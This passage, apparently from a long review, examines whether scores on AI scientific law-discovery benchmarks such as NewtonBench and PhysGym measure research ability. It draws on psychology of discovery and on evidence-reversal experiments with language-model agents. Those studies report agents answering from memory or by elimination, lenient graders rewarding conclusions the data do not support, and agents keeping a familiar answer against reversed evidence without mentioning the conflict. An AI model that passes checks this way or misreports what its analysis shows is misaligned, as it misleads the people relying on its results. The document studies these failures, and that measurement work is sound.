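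Difficulty is no better a guide to validity. Faulty rubrics make full marks on *fractional* and *circle* hard to get, so a low score there is weak evidence of poor research ability. An easy world may require real experimental skill and still be useless for comparing current models because all of them pass it.

### How often designers offer evidence

Benchmark designers collect little of the evidence that these accounts require. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

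| What the paper did | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used constructed tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |

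The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design was closer to what users want. Nearly half of the definitions covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness. The most relevant figure for simulated worlds is the 31.2% that made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but it does not show how often results in the two settings agreed.

The percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper and stops before the law-discovery benchmarks of 2026.

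*Measuring what Matters* uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a worked example. It judges the set generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but says more clarity is needed when people also interpret the scores as a measure of logical reasoning. DiscoverPhysics could lead people to generalize further, from laws of motion in a simulator to science in general.

### The proposal to build networks first

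Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should return to Cronbach and Meehl. Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's definition demands too much, because nobody has shown that a broad ability such as reasoning exists inside a language model. Research on the internal workings of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as addition. Freiesleben also considers Kane's approach too weak, because it gives researchers little help in working out what the construct is.

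Freiesleben therefore proposes that researchers define the network before they write any test. They would list the tasks that make up an ability and its expected relations to other abilities, build a benchmark for each task, and check whether the scores of many models correlate as expected. If the scores do not, they must revise either the benchmarks or the network. Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example, borrowing a well-supported theory of human abilities in which reasoning, working memory and processing speed are among several broad abilities that tend to correlate.

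The borrowing is the weakest part of the proposal. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers cannot assume that a human test, or the theory behind it, applies to language models. The condition that has to hold is measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution of the score X, ξ is the level of the ability, and g is the group that the test-taker belongs to. In words, a person and a model with the same level of the ability should have the same chance of each score. Without this, similar scores can have quite different causes. On a personality questionnaire, a model that gives the same answer to every question can come out with an average, human-looking profile, because the scoring reverses some of the questions.

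Freiesleben anticipates the objection and replies that a human theory is only a starting point. It keeps words such as "reasoning" close to what readers take them to mean, and researchers can revise it for models. But it is hard to decide when to revise it. Freiesleben thinks that when scores conflict with the network, researchers should often doubt the benchmark first. Yet some studies find models with very high reasoning scores and very low working memory scores, which would be unexpected under the human theory. If designers then rewrote their benchmarks until the two scores rose together, they could hide a real difference between models and people. The proposal would be safer if researchers could change a benchmark only after finding evidence of a fault other than the surprising correlation.

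Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, reports that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben expects this work to be easier with language models, because one model can take any number of tests. But the number of models also matters. With 11 models, as in the first DiscoverPhysics results, an observed correlation of 0.6 between two tests has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.88. Models from one developer also share much of their training, so the effective number of independent models is even smaller. Factor analyses of scores from larger sets of models only partly ease this problem.

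### The premises behind a law-discovery score

Since nobody has an agreed network for scientific discovery, a more practical course is to follow Kane and write out what the inference from score to science assumes. It has six premises:

1. The score reflects reasoning about the data, rather than recall of the answer or skill at pleasing the grader.
2. Scientific discovery is to a useful degree one ability, so that an agent's skill at some discovery problems is a guide to its skill at others.
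3. The benchmark task contains enough of that ability.
4. Agents that do better in simulated worlds also do better on similar problems with real data.
5. Gains from training on the benchmark carry over to other research tasks.
6. Scores predict research results that experts accept.

The three claims that people draw from scores need different parts of this list.

| Claim | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
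| (a) A model with a high score is good at research | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, for differences between models at one time |
| (b) Rising scores show that research ability is rising | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, for differences between generations, and 5 for any part of the rise that came from training on similar tasks |
| (c) Training that raises the score also raises research ability | 5, together with 1 and 6 for the change that training causes; 2, 3 and 4 make 5 more plausible |

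A premise can hold for one claim and fail for another. Suppose recall of known laws adds ten points to every model's score. Every score is then too high, which is a problem for claim (a) if a buyer takes the number at face value. The rise between generations is unaffected, so claim (b) still holds. If instead each generation recalls more laws than the last, part of the rise comes from recall rather than real progress. Claim (c) requires the gain to come from better reasoning, however the model earned its original score.

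Strong direct evidence for premise 6 would make some of the other premises unnecessary. If a large study of current models found that high scorers produced many more accepted results, a buyer could use the score to choose among those models without knowing why it worked, as the employer does with the block test. The buyer would have much less reason to trust the score of a model trained on simulated worlds.

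## Whether scientific discovery is one ability

A law-discovery benchmark tests agents on one kind of scientific problem. Its scores help predict performance on other kinds only if premise 2 holds, meaning that agents good at some discovery problems tend to be good at others. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over whether any method of discovery works across fields, and whether people who are good at discovery in one field have an advantage in another. A shared method would not guarantee that advantage. Accountants and engineers use the same arithmetic, but a good accountant can make a poor engineer because the rest of the work differs.

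### Simon's case for a general method

The philosopher Karl Popper denied that discovery has a logic. He thought that how someone comes up with a new theory is a question for psychology, and that logic applies only afterwards, when scientists test it. Many different laws fit any finite set of observations, so no rule can identify the true one from the data with certainty.

Downes points out in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon was an early defender of the opposite view. Simon's 1973 paper *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* separates finding a pattern in data from predicting that the pattern will continue. Someone who sees the numbers 3, 6, 12, 24 can describe them compactly as "start at 3 and keep doubling", and the description fits these four numbers whatever comes next. Some ways of searching for such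 descriptions are much faster than others. For Simon, a logic of discovery is a set of standards for searching well, and it doesn't have to guarantee that the result is true.

Simon, Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow tried to show this kind of search at work in a series of programs called BACON, after the philosopher Francis Bacon. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, set out the three rules that BACON uses to relate two quantities:

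- If they rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, compute their product.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, show how BACON derives Kepler's third law from a table of planets. The table below rounds their figures. D is a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P is its orbital period in days.

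| Planet | D | P | D/P (× 1,000) | D²/P (× 1,000) | D³/P² (× 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 88 | 4.40 | 1.70 | 7.50 |
| Venus | 0.722 | 224 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 7.50 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 365 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 7.50 |
| Mars | 1.525 | 688 | 2.22 | 3.38 | 7.50 |
| Jupiter | 5.209 | 4,340 | 1.20 | 6.25 | 7.50 |
| Saturn | 9.543 | 10,765 | 0.89 | 8.46 | 7.50 |

BACON starts with only the D and P columns. They rise together, so it computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies the ratio by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies them to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet. BACON outputs the general hypothesis that D³/P² is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

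BACON found many other laws with a few additions to the same rules, none of which is about planets. When there are more than two variables, it holds all but one fixed, finds a law, and treats the constants in that law as new data. For a gas, it first finds that pressure times volume is constant, then how that constant depends on temperature, and then on the amount of gas. BACON can also introduce a new property. For example, the final temperature of a mixture depends on which liquids went into it, so the program gives each liquid a number, which physicists call its specific heat.

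This last result is Black's law. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) report in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* that they had debugged early versions of BACON mainly on the laws of Kepler, Ohm and Snell, and had not built it with Black's law in mind.

Simon and his colleagues call BACON's rules weak methods, meaning techniques that need little prior knowledge of the problem. Experts usually rely on strong methods, which are faster because they use the known structure of a field. But nobody has strong methods for a truly new problem, so a scientist working on one has to search by trial and error, as a beginner does. If that is right, weak methods matter most at the frontier of a field, where discoveries are made.

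The discovery of the formula for hydrogen's spectrum fits this account. Johann Balmer, a geometry teacher at a Swiss school, learned at a physics lecture in 1884 about the four known wavelengths in the light from hydrogen. Working from those numbers alone, he found a formula that fitted them and correctly predicted further wavelengths. No theory explained the formula until Niels Bohr produced one some thirty years later.

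In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without telling them what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Their search methods resembled BACON's.

BACON searches only for laws, but scientists also have to choose experiments. In 1988 David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar proposed that discovery is a search in two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. They asked people to work out what the "repeat" key did on a programmable toy vehicle. Some thought of the correct rule and then tested it, while others could not think of it and had to generalise from the results of their experiments. The two searches affect each other, since scientists use hypotheses to choose experiments, and surprising results can lead them to new hypotheses. This account isn't specific to toy vehicles, so it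 could describe a chemist's work equally well.

Even so, this is a case for general methods, not for a single ability. Simon and his colleagues write that there is "no unitary activity" called scientific discovery, and list designing experiments, inventing instruments and forming theories, among other activities. These can be quite separate, even in their own examples. BACON could find laws in both physics and chemistry but could not invent an instrument. BACON had four main heuristics, while AM, Douglas Lenat's program for proposing new mathematical concepts, needed hundreds of rules and 115 starting concepts.

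### What BACON did not have to find

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, object that programs like BACON start from representations that people have prepared by hand. Kepler did not start with a table of only distances and periods, as BACON did. Someone had to decide that these were the quantities to compare, rather than, say, a planet's brightness or the shape of its orbit. On this view, that decision was harder than finding the relation between them, which is what BACON did.

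The program BACON, for example, rediscovered Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it passes from air into water. Under this law, the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction have a constant ratio. BACON's programmers gave it the sines, so it only had to divide one column by the other.

Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, checked whether a program would have found Snell's law from the figures that scientists had at the time. For centuries, the standard source was a table of angles by the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. For light entering water, the table gives 8 degrees, then 15.5, then 22.5, with each step half a degree smaller than the last. These numbers fit a quadratic formula perfectly, so a program that looked for the best fit would have found the quadratic and missed Snell's law. The pattern probably arose because ancient astronomers constructed tables with steadily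 shrinking steps. Kepler recognised that someone had adjusted the version he used, and he trusted his own calculations over it. To do this, he needed to know how people made such tables, which a program could not have learned from the numbers alone.

Heeffer also argues that Kepler did not find the third law by looking for patterns in data. Kepler believed that God had arranged the planets according to geometry and music, and spent years trying to fit proportions from those subjects to the observations. But Heeffer concedes that nobody knows exactly how Kepler thought of the law, so the claim that pattern-finding played no part is too strong.

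By his own account, Kepler found the law in 1618, after seventeen years of work on Tycho Brahe's observations. Four of Qin and Simon's 14 volunteers found it during an experiment in which they were given the two columns of numbers. The comparison is rough because Kepler was also working on many other problems, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lay in deciding which numbers to compare and what kind of relation to look for. The replication is therefore good evidence that ordinary people can do what BACON does, but weaker evidence that this was the hard part of Kepler's discovery.

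Another of Heeffer's objections returns to Popper's point that many laws fit the same data. An early version of BACON used three invented planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Kepler's law fits them, but so does

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10.

Heeffer considers this quadratic simpler than Kepler's law and suspects that the programmers chose rules that would lead to the law. This objection is less convincing because a quadratic has three adjustable constants and can fit any three planets at different distances, while Kepler's law has only one constant. A fourth planet would also distinguish the two formulas, since at a distance of 16 Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69.

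Simon and his colleagues answered the charge that BACON began with the right variables partly by limiting their claim. They said from the start that BACON does not gather data, design experiments or invent instruments. Langley, Simon, Bradshaw and Zytkow later guessed, without data to support the figure, that scientists spend only 1 to 10 percent of their time finding laws in data. They also denied hiding the answers in the program, though they knew of no formal way to test this and relied on inspecting the code themselves. BACON's rediscovery of Black's law is better evidence, because they had written the rules with other laws in mind, but people still chose the variables.

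A more ambitious reply is that the missing parts are also searches, which other programs can carry out. Langley and Zytkow describe FAHRENHEIT, a successor to BACON that finds the limits within which a law holds. It tries larger and larger values until the law fails, then narrows down the point of failure. KEKADA plans series of experiments. According to *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (1990), it works on several different problems but would not be a good experimental scientist in its existing form. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) extends the same idea to the choice of variables. It adds two search spaces, one of ways to represent data and one of types of experiment, to Klahr and Dunbar's original two.

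Chalmers and colleagues reject this kind of reply in advance. They argue that nobody can separate perception from the rest of thought, even in principle, so adding a module that supplies representations would not fix a program like BACON. The main question is whether a general method can choose what to measure, or whether that choice depends throughout on what the scientist knows and is trying to explain.

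The history of Black's law gives some support to both sides. Joseph Black explained measurements that were 25 to 35 years old, after other capable scientists had failed. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that he succeeded by distinguishing the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity, and by assuming that the total quantity stays the same when liquids mix. With that assumption, they write, almost no search is needed. So Black succeeded mainly because he had the right concept, which supports the critics. But the same distinction also separates mass from density, so a scientist could have carried it over from another field.

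### Scientists outside their own field

Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories, sitting in on meetings, interviewing scientists and reading their drafts. Many new ideas arose in the weekly laboratory meeting, as colleagues questioned one another's results. The analogies scientists used there came mostly from closely related biology rather than distant fields. This suggests that discovery depends heavily on detailed local knowledge, and that part of the ability belongs to the group. But Dunbar watched biologists doing biology, so his study, like arguments about programs and historical figures, cannot show whether living scientists keep their skills when they change subject.

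Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, tested this more directly. They gave participants the same two theories of why people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions, and asked them to design experiments to decide between the theories. The participants were four psychologists who specialised in memory, six who worked on social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates. The two groups of psychologists had similar experience and numbers of publications.

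The experiments took place in a simulated laboratory, much like the worlds in a law-discovery benchmark. Participants set six variables, such as the time between study sessions and the type of memory test, and predicted the results. A mathematical model of memory produced the data, with a little random noise. Participants could run as many experiments as they liked in 40 minutes. Schunn and Anderson divided the students into two groups by their scores on a mathematics admissions test, to check whether general reasoning ability alone could explain any advantage the researchers had.

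| Behaviour | Memory researchers (4) | Other psychologists (6) | Students, higher maths scores (14) | Students, lower maths scores (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned either theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking basic rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged at least one theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment in which nearly everything, or almost nothing, was remembered | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

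The first three rows show general skills, in which the psychologists from other areas matched the memory researchers. Both groups also recognised when the effect of one variable depended on another, and rarely mistook noise for a real effect. Across ten general skills, the two groups of researchers did about equally well and far better than the students. The two groups of students differed little, so mathematical ability does not explain the gap. The researchers had probably acquired these skills through years of research.

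The skill in the last row depends on knowing about memory, but the differences there are small enough to be due to chance. Other specific skills separated the groups more clearly. The memory researchers were more likely to vary the type of memory test, because they knew that results often depend on it. They also always kept the gap between study sessions in the same range as the delay before the test, which mattered for one of the theories. The other psychologists often didn't match the two, and they did no better than the students across the three specific skills.

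The general skills were not enough to solve the problem. All four memory researchers worked out that one of the theories was wrong, and far fewer people in the other groups did. Jan Maarten Schraagen found a similar pattern in 1993 with a problem about how people taste cola. Psychologists from other areas planned their studies as systematically as specialists in the senses, but specialists rated the non-specialists' designs much lower, and many of those designs would have failed for practical reasons.

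Ten researchers are too few to establish that two groups are equally skilled, and all ten were psychologists, who share many experimental methods. In 1983, James Voss and colleagues compared fields that are further apart by asking participants how to raise crop production in the Soviet Union. Chemists did no better than undergraduates. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to apply them. Schunn and Anderson's own experiment gave participants the theories and variables, so it did not test the step that Chalmers and colleagues consider most important. It also compared group averages, which do not show whether the individuals who were best at one skill were also best at the others.

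### People controlling simulated systems

Another line of research does compare individuals. In the 1980s Dietrich Dörner and colleagues asked 48 people to act as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with about 2,000 variables. How well people did had little to do with their intelligence test scores, and some psychologists took this as a sign of a separate ability to handle complex systems. Critics replied that the goal was vague and that a single long run is an unreliable measure, which weakens its correlation with any other test.

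Joachim Funke, Samuel Greiff and others therefore turned to sets of small systems that take a few minutes each. A participant changes some inputs, watches the outputs, draws a diagram of what affects what, and then tries to bring the outputs to target values. The first part, working out what affects what, is close to finding a hidden law. A 2015 meta-analysis led by Matthias Stadler found an average correlation of about 0.43 between control of simulated systems and intelligence, so the two share about 18% of their variance.

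Psychologists disagree about whether the rest is useful. In 2012 Sascha Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke tested 222 university students and found that scores on the small systems helped predict school grades even after accounting for scores on a test of abstract reasoning. In 2016 a group led by André Kretzschmar, which included Greiff, measured intelligence with a much broader set of tests and found that scores on the small systems no longer helped predict grades. The earlier result may therefore have come from parts of intelligence that a single reasoning test misses.

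The evidence from work is a little more favourable. In 2011, Daniel Danner, Funke and colleagues reported a study of 173 employees who took intelligence tests and managed simulated systems. Intelligence was the best predictor of income and social status, but success with the simulations helped to predict supervisors' ratings even after accounting for intelligence. Funke later argued that the small systems leave out much of what makes real problems complex, so their results may not apply to tasks like running Lohhausen.

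### What each view predicts about a law-discovery score

On Simon's view, agents that are good at finding laws of motion should also be good at finding laws in chemistry or biology, if they know each subject about equally well. A benchmark score should be most useful for new problems, where no agent has strong methods, and less useful in mature fields where knowledge makes most of the search unnecessary.

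If Chalmers and colleagues are right, the ranking of agents should hold only for problems in which someone has already chosen the variables. A researcher could test this by giving the same agents the same observations both as a tidy table of the relevant quantities and as raw records full of irrelevant ones. If the agents that did best with the table had no advantage with the raw records, the law-discovery score would be a poor guide to problems whose variables nobody has yet chosen.

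Schunn and Anderson's results suggest that skill at discovery carries over only partly to an unfamiliar field. A high-scoring agent should still design orderly experiments and read the results carefully, but it should also make practical mistakes and miss the variable that a specialist would check first. The score would then predict the quality of an agent's methods better than the correctness of its conclusions. Separate scores for choosing experiments, proposing laws and interpreting data would be more informative than a single pass rate, because an agent might be strong in one and weak in another.

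The research on simulated systems raises the possibility that a law-discovery score predicts success at other scientific problems (premise 2) only because it reflects general reasoning, which cheaper tests already measure. A buyer could still rely on the score, but the experiments in simulated worlds would have added little. Testing this requires scores from many models on many benchmarks, to see whether a general factor accounts for most of the differences between the models.

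All these predictions come from studies of people and of much simpler programs, and they may not hold for language models. A psychologist who studies social behaviour has usually read little about memory, whereas a language model has probably read a great deal about both. Differences in knowledge between fields may therefore matter less for models than they did for Schunn and Anderson's researchers. Models could still be weak in practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down.

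## Whether a high score comes from reasoning about the data

Language models have read so much published science that an agent can sometimes give the right law without analysing any data. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models only the variables in 118 published formulas, and every model they tested could reproduce 11 of the formulas. An agent can also get the right answer by ruling out the alternatives, or gain credit from a grader that is too lenient. Premise 1 is that a high score comes from reasoning about the data instead. Benchmark designers have mostly tried to ensure this by choosing laws that no model could remember.

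### Altered versions of known laws

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) takes a known law from each of 12 areas of physics and changes its form. Each law has three series of changes, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. In the gravity series shown below, F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance between them.

| Version | Law |
|---|---|
| Real | F = G m₁m₂ / r² |
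| Easy | F = G′ m₁m₂ / r^1.5 |
| Medium | F = G′ (m₁m₂)² / r^1.5 |
| Hard | F = G′ (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 |

This gives 108 altered laws, and the agent is tested on each in three settings, making 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, it chooses the inputs and observes the law's output. In the other two, the law is one step in a longer calculation. For the speed of sound, for example, the agent controls a gas chamber and sees only how long an echo takes to return from a wall, so it has to calculate the speed from that time. The agent has ten rounds of experiments per task, with up to 20 measurements in each round. An answer is correct if its form matches the hidden law, whatever the values of the constants. A language model judges this, and it agreed with human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs.

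GPT-5, the best of the 11 models, solved 72.9% of the tasks overall and 29.9% of those that combined a hard law with the most complex setting. Models that answer without first reasoning at length solved fewer than 10%.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models could answer without data. GPT-4.1 got 35% right on an older set of problems, which rearranges textbook equations to solve for a different variable. Every model scored zero on NewtonBench, so its alterations did stop models from answering from memory.

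Altering the laws did not stop models from starting with a remembered law and trying similar ones. Zheng and colleagues describe two attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash at an altered law of heat transfer. In the textbook law, the heat needed to warm an object is its mass times its specific heat times the rise in temperature. In the altered law, the specific heat is raised to the power 2.5. Both attempts began by testing the textbook law, which the data contradicted.

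In the successful attempt, the model found that doubling the specific heat multiplied the heat by about 5.7. Since 2^2.5 is also about 5.7, it tried that power, checked it against new measurements and submitted the right law. The model did reason about the data, but it had recalled almost everything else in the formula and had only one exponent to find. In the other attempt, the model could also run Python code, which it used to try squaring the rise in temperature and then the specific heat. Neither worked, and it then submitted the textbook law, which did not fit its own data.

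Wiemann and colleagues object that interactive physics benchmarks typically change the parameters of known laws and name the relevant variables in advance, which leaves the conceptual part of discovery largely untested. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which uses NewtonBench as one of its tests, also notes that the variables are known from the start. The objection about parameters is a little too strong for NewtonBench, because its harder versions also change the form of the law. The hard law of gravity above, for instance, adds the masses instead of multiplying them.

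It is unclear how much remembering the original law helps a model. GPT-5 did worse on laws further from the original, but those laws are also more complicated. If familiarity mattered a lot, models should do better on altered versions of famous laws than of less famous ones. Zheng and colleagues found no clear sign of this, though their twelve laws are too few to settle the question. In their figures, average accuracy was about 39% for the seven laws that web pages mention often and 33% for the other five, but the highest accuracy was on one of those five, the speed of sound in a gas.

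Some alterations may even penalise good physical sense. A physicist would reject one altered law of heat conduction before testing it, because it adds an area to a temperature difference and the two have different units.

An agent could also succeed by elimination. Zheng and colleagues prove that every task can be solved if the measurements are exact, and their proof provides a method. The hidden law belongs to a finite list of possible forms, so a program can take measurements at suitable points, try to fit each form, and keep the only one that fits. Such a program would satisfy premise 1, since the data determine its answer, but it would never need an idea that was not on the list.

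A benchmark's protection against recall can also weaken once its answers are published. Zheng and colleagues printed all 108 altered laws in October 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them. Anyone who uses the benchmark now would need to repeat the test without data to check for recall.

### Hiding what the problem is about

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the true laws and varies how much the agent knows about the problem. It turns 97 physics problems into simulations in which the agent sets some quantities, observes another, and has to find the equation that connects them. An agent that knows it is studying a pendulum, and sees variables called "length" and "gravity", can recall the standard formula, but with unlabelled variables it has to experiment. The table shows the share of problems each model solved at four levels of information.

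| What the agent is told | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: the full problem, with the meaning and usual name of each variable | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| Level 2: meanings and names only | 49% | 41% | 21% |
| Level 3: names only | 36% | 32% | 22% |
| Level 4: variables labelled only by number | 31% | 28% | 12% |

Success roughly halved between the first level and the last. In successful attempts, Gemini and o4-mini also ran more experiments as information was removed, averaging about 7 to 11 at level 1 and about 20 at level 4. Neither solved any problem with ten or more variables except at level 1. A score on fully described problems is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent learns from experiments alone.

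However, the fall does not measure recall alone, because at level 1 an agent can also derive the equation from the description and the laws of physics. Scientists reason this way too, but it is not reasoning about data. Knowledge can also mislead. Chen and colleagues found that models solved some problems only when they had less information, and took this as a sign that models use knowledge inconsistently. Chance differences between attempts could produce the same pattern.

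PhysGym is also lenient in two ways. An agent may submit one hypothesis during its experiments and learn whether it matches the true equation, which no scientist can do. The final answer counts as correct if either an algebra program or a language model accepts it, so a wrong equation passes if either accepts it by mistake. Chen and colleagues added the language model because the algebra program rejected some correct equations.

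### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

A tester can also change the data and see whether the agent's answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, using questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. The agent receives a study's data files and a multiple-choice question about the study's findings.

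Zhang and Li first show that no grader can tell from a single run whether the answer depended on the data. Two agents could carry out the same analysis of the original data and give the same correct answer, even though only one of them would have changed its answer if the data had pointed to another option. A grader that sees only the original run has identical material from both agents, so it must give them the same grade, even if it reads every step of the analysis.

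Zhang and Li therefore ran each agent on several versions of the same files. In one version, they shuffled and renamed the cells but left the evidence intact. In another, they removed the evidence, for example by deleting the relevant gene. In a third, they reversed it, so that the data supported a different option. For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that identifies the answer the data support, and used it to check every edit. They also had to remove traces of the editing, because during development one agent had found an old file name inside a compressed file and worked out from it that data had been swapped.

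Their measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), is the share of runs that meet three conditions together:

EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c* and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = c′ ]

E is the original data, W is the version with the evidence withdrawn, and R is the version with the evidence reversed. The agent's answer on each version is a, the official answer is c*, and the answer that the reversed data support is c′. The term flag(W) means the agent reported that the data could not support an answer. To count, an agent must be right on the original data, change its answer or report a problem when the evidence is withdrawn, and follow the evidence when it is reversed.

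One question is which gene identified endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a study of the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the official answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li removed the evidence in one version of the data by deleting PECAM1 from the files. They reversed it in another by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 had the pattern expected of an endothelial gene. All 16 runs were correct on the original data.

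| Runs | Evidence withdrawn | Evidence reversed | Counts towards EGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1, with a report that the data do not support an answer | PAX7 | Yes |
| 2 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| 11 (all other runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

Ordinary accuracy on this question is 16/16 (100%), and EGA is 3/16 (19%). Of the 13 runs that count toward accuracy but not EGA, the two by GPT-5.6 Terra fit a pattern of elimination. The other options are well-known markers of different cells, so an agent can choose PECAM1 without measuring it. The remaining 11 runs fit a pattern of recall. In one of those 11, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the files and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

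The results across all 18 questions show a similar gap.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Follows reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data, 83% without any data, and 41% on EGA. Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, but this is weak evidence that it is the most careful analyst. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer when the evidence was removed but didn't report that anything was missing. An erratic agent might do the same. When Zhang and Li required an explicit report, every agent's score fell to between 17% and 28%.

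To test whether prior knowledge was competing with the data, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions where this was possible. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With data, it hardly changed, going from 94% to 91%. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%. The agents could analyse the data well enough, but they often kept the familiar answer when they recognised the genes.

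One comparison fits this explanation less well. If agents ignore reversed evidence because they know the answer, they should follow it less often on questions they can answer without data. They followed it in 62% of runs on those questions and 57% of runs on the others. The experiment with hidden names is stronger evidence because it changes what the same agents can recognise in the same questions.

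### What the 41% means

Fewer than 59% of the answers may have come from memory, because an agent can have support for an answer from both its knowledge and its analysis, and keep the answer when one of them fails. Keeping it may even be right. When Zhang and Li moved the activity of the gene RHO from rod cells in the eye to cone cells in the data, Claude Sonnet 5 said that the RHO column looked mislabelled and kept the textbook answer. Many biologists would also suspect an error in the file before they doubted the textbook.

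Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that were biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. So sensible doubt explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

The question format explains another part. The questions normally have no option to decline, although agents could report separately that the data were inadequate. When Zhang and Li added an option to answer that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs where evidence had been withdrawn and never in runs with the original data.

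Having a grader read the whole analysis did not solve the problem. Zhang and Li gave a language model the official answer and a condensed record of each run on reversed data. Given one run that followed the evidence and one that did not, the grader preferred the first only about 12% of the time. The figure rose to about 82% after they told the grader that matching the official answer was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the conclusion. DiscoverPhysics also grades explanations against a prepared rubric, so its grader could reward a conclusion that the agent's experiments did not support.

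The evidence comes from a small and unusual set of questions. A single statistic could settle only 22 of the 193 questions in that part of BAISBench, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data did not support the official answer. With 18 questions left, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 follows reversed evidence is 39% to 80%. The questions are also especially easy to answer from memory because they ask about published findings.

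Law-discovery tasks with invented laws should suffer less from this problem. NewtonBench has nine altered laws of gravity that use the same few variables, so an agent that always gave a remembered answer could get few of them right. In this respect, the benchmark already includes reversed evidence across several tasks. An agent that accurately predicts new paths in an unpublished DiscoverPhysics world must also have used its data, because nothing it has read contains that world's constants.

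Zhang and Li found some support for this in four problems with artificial genetic data, where agents had little to remember. When they reversed the data, the Claude agents' answers changed to match 53% of the time, about as often as repeated runs on unchanged data agreed (47%). The agents mostly failed these problems because their estimates were imprecise. On one problem, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 from the original data and −1.87 from the reversed data. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it scored zero both times, even though its estimate reversed exactly as the data did.

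The results give more reason to doubt that success in invented worlds carries over to real science. An agent may follow the data well when it has no expectations about the answer, but keep to an accepted view when real data contradict it. Those may be the cases where a discovery matters most. Newer models also usually know more, so on benchmarks built from published findings, recall could explain part of the rise in scores that claim (b) relies on.

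### Whether agents change their minds

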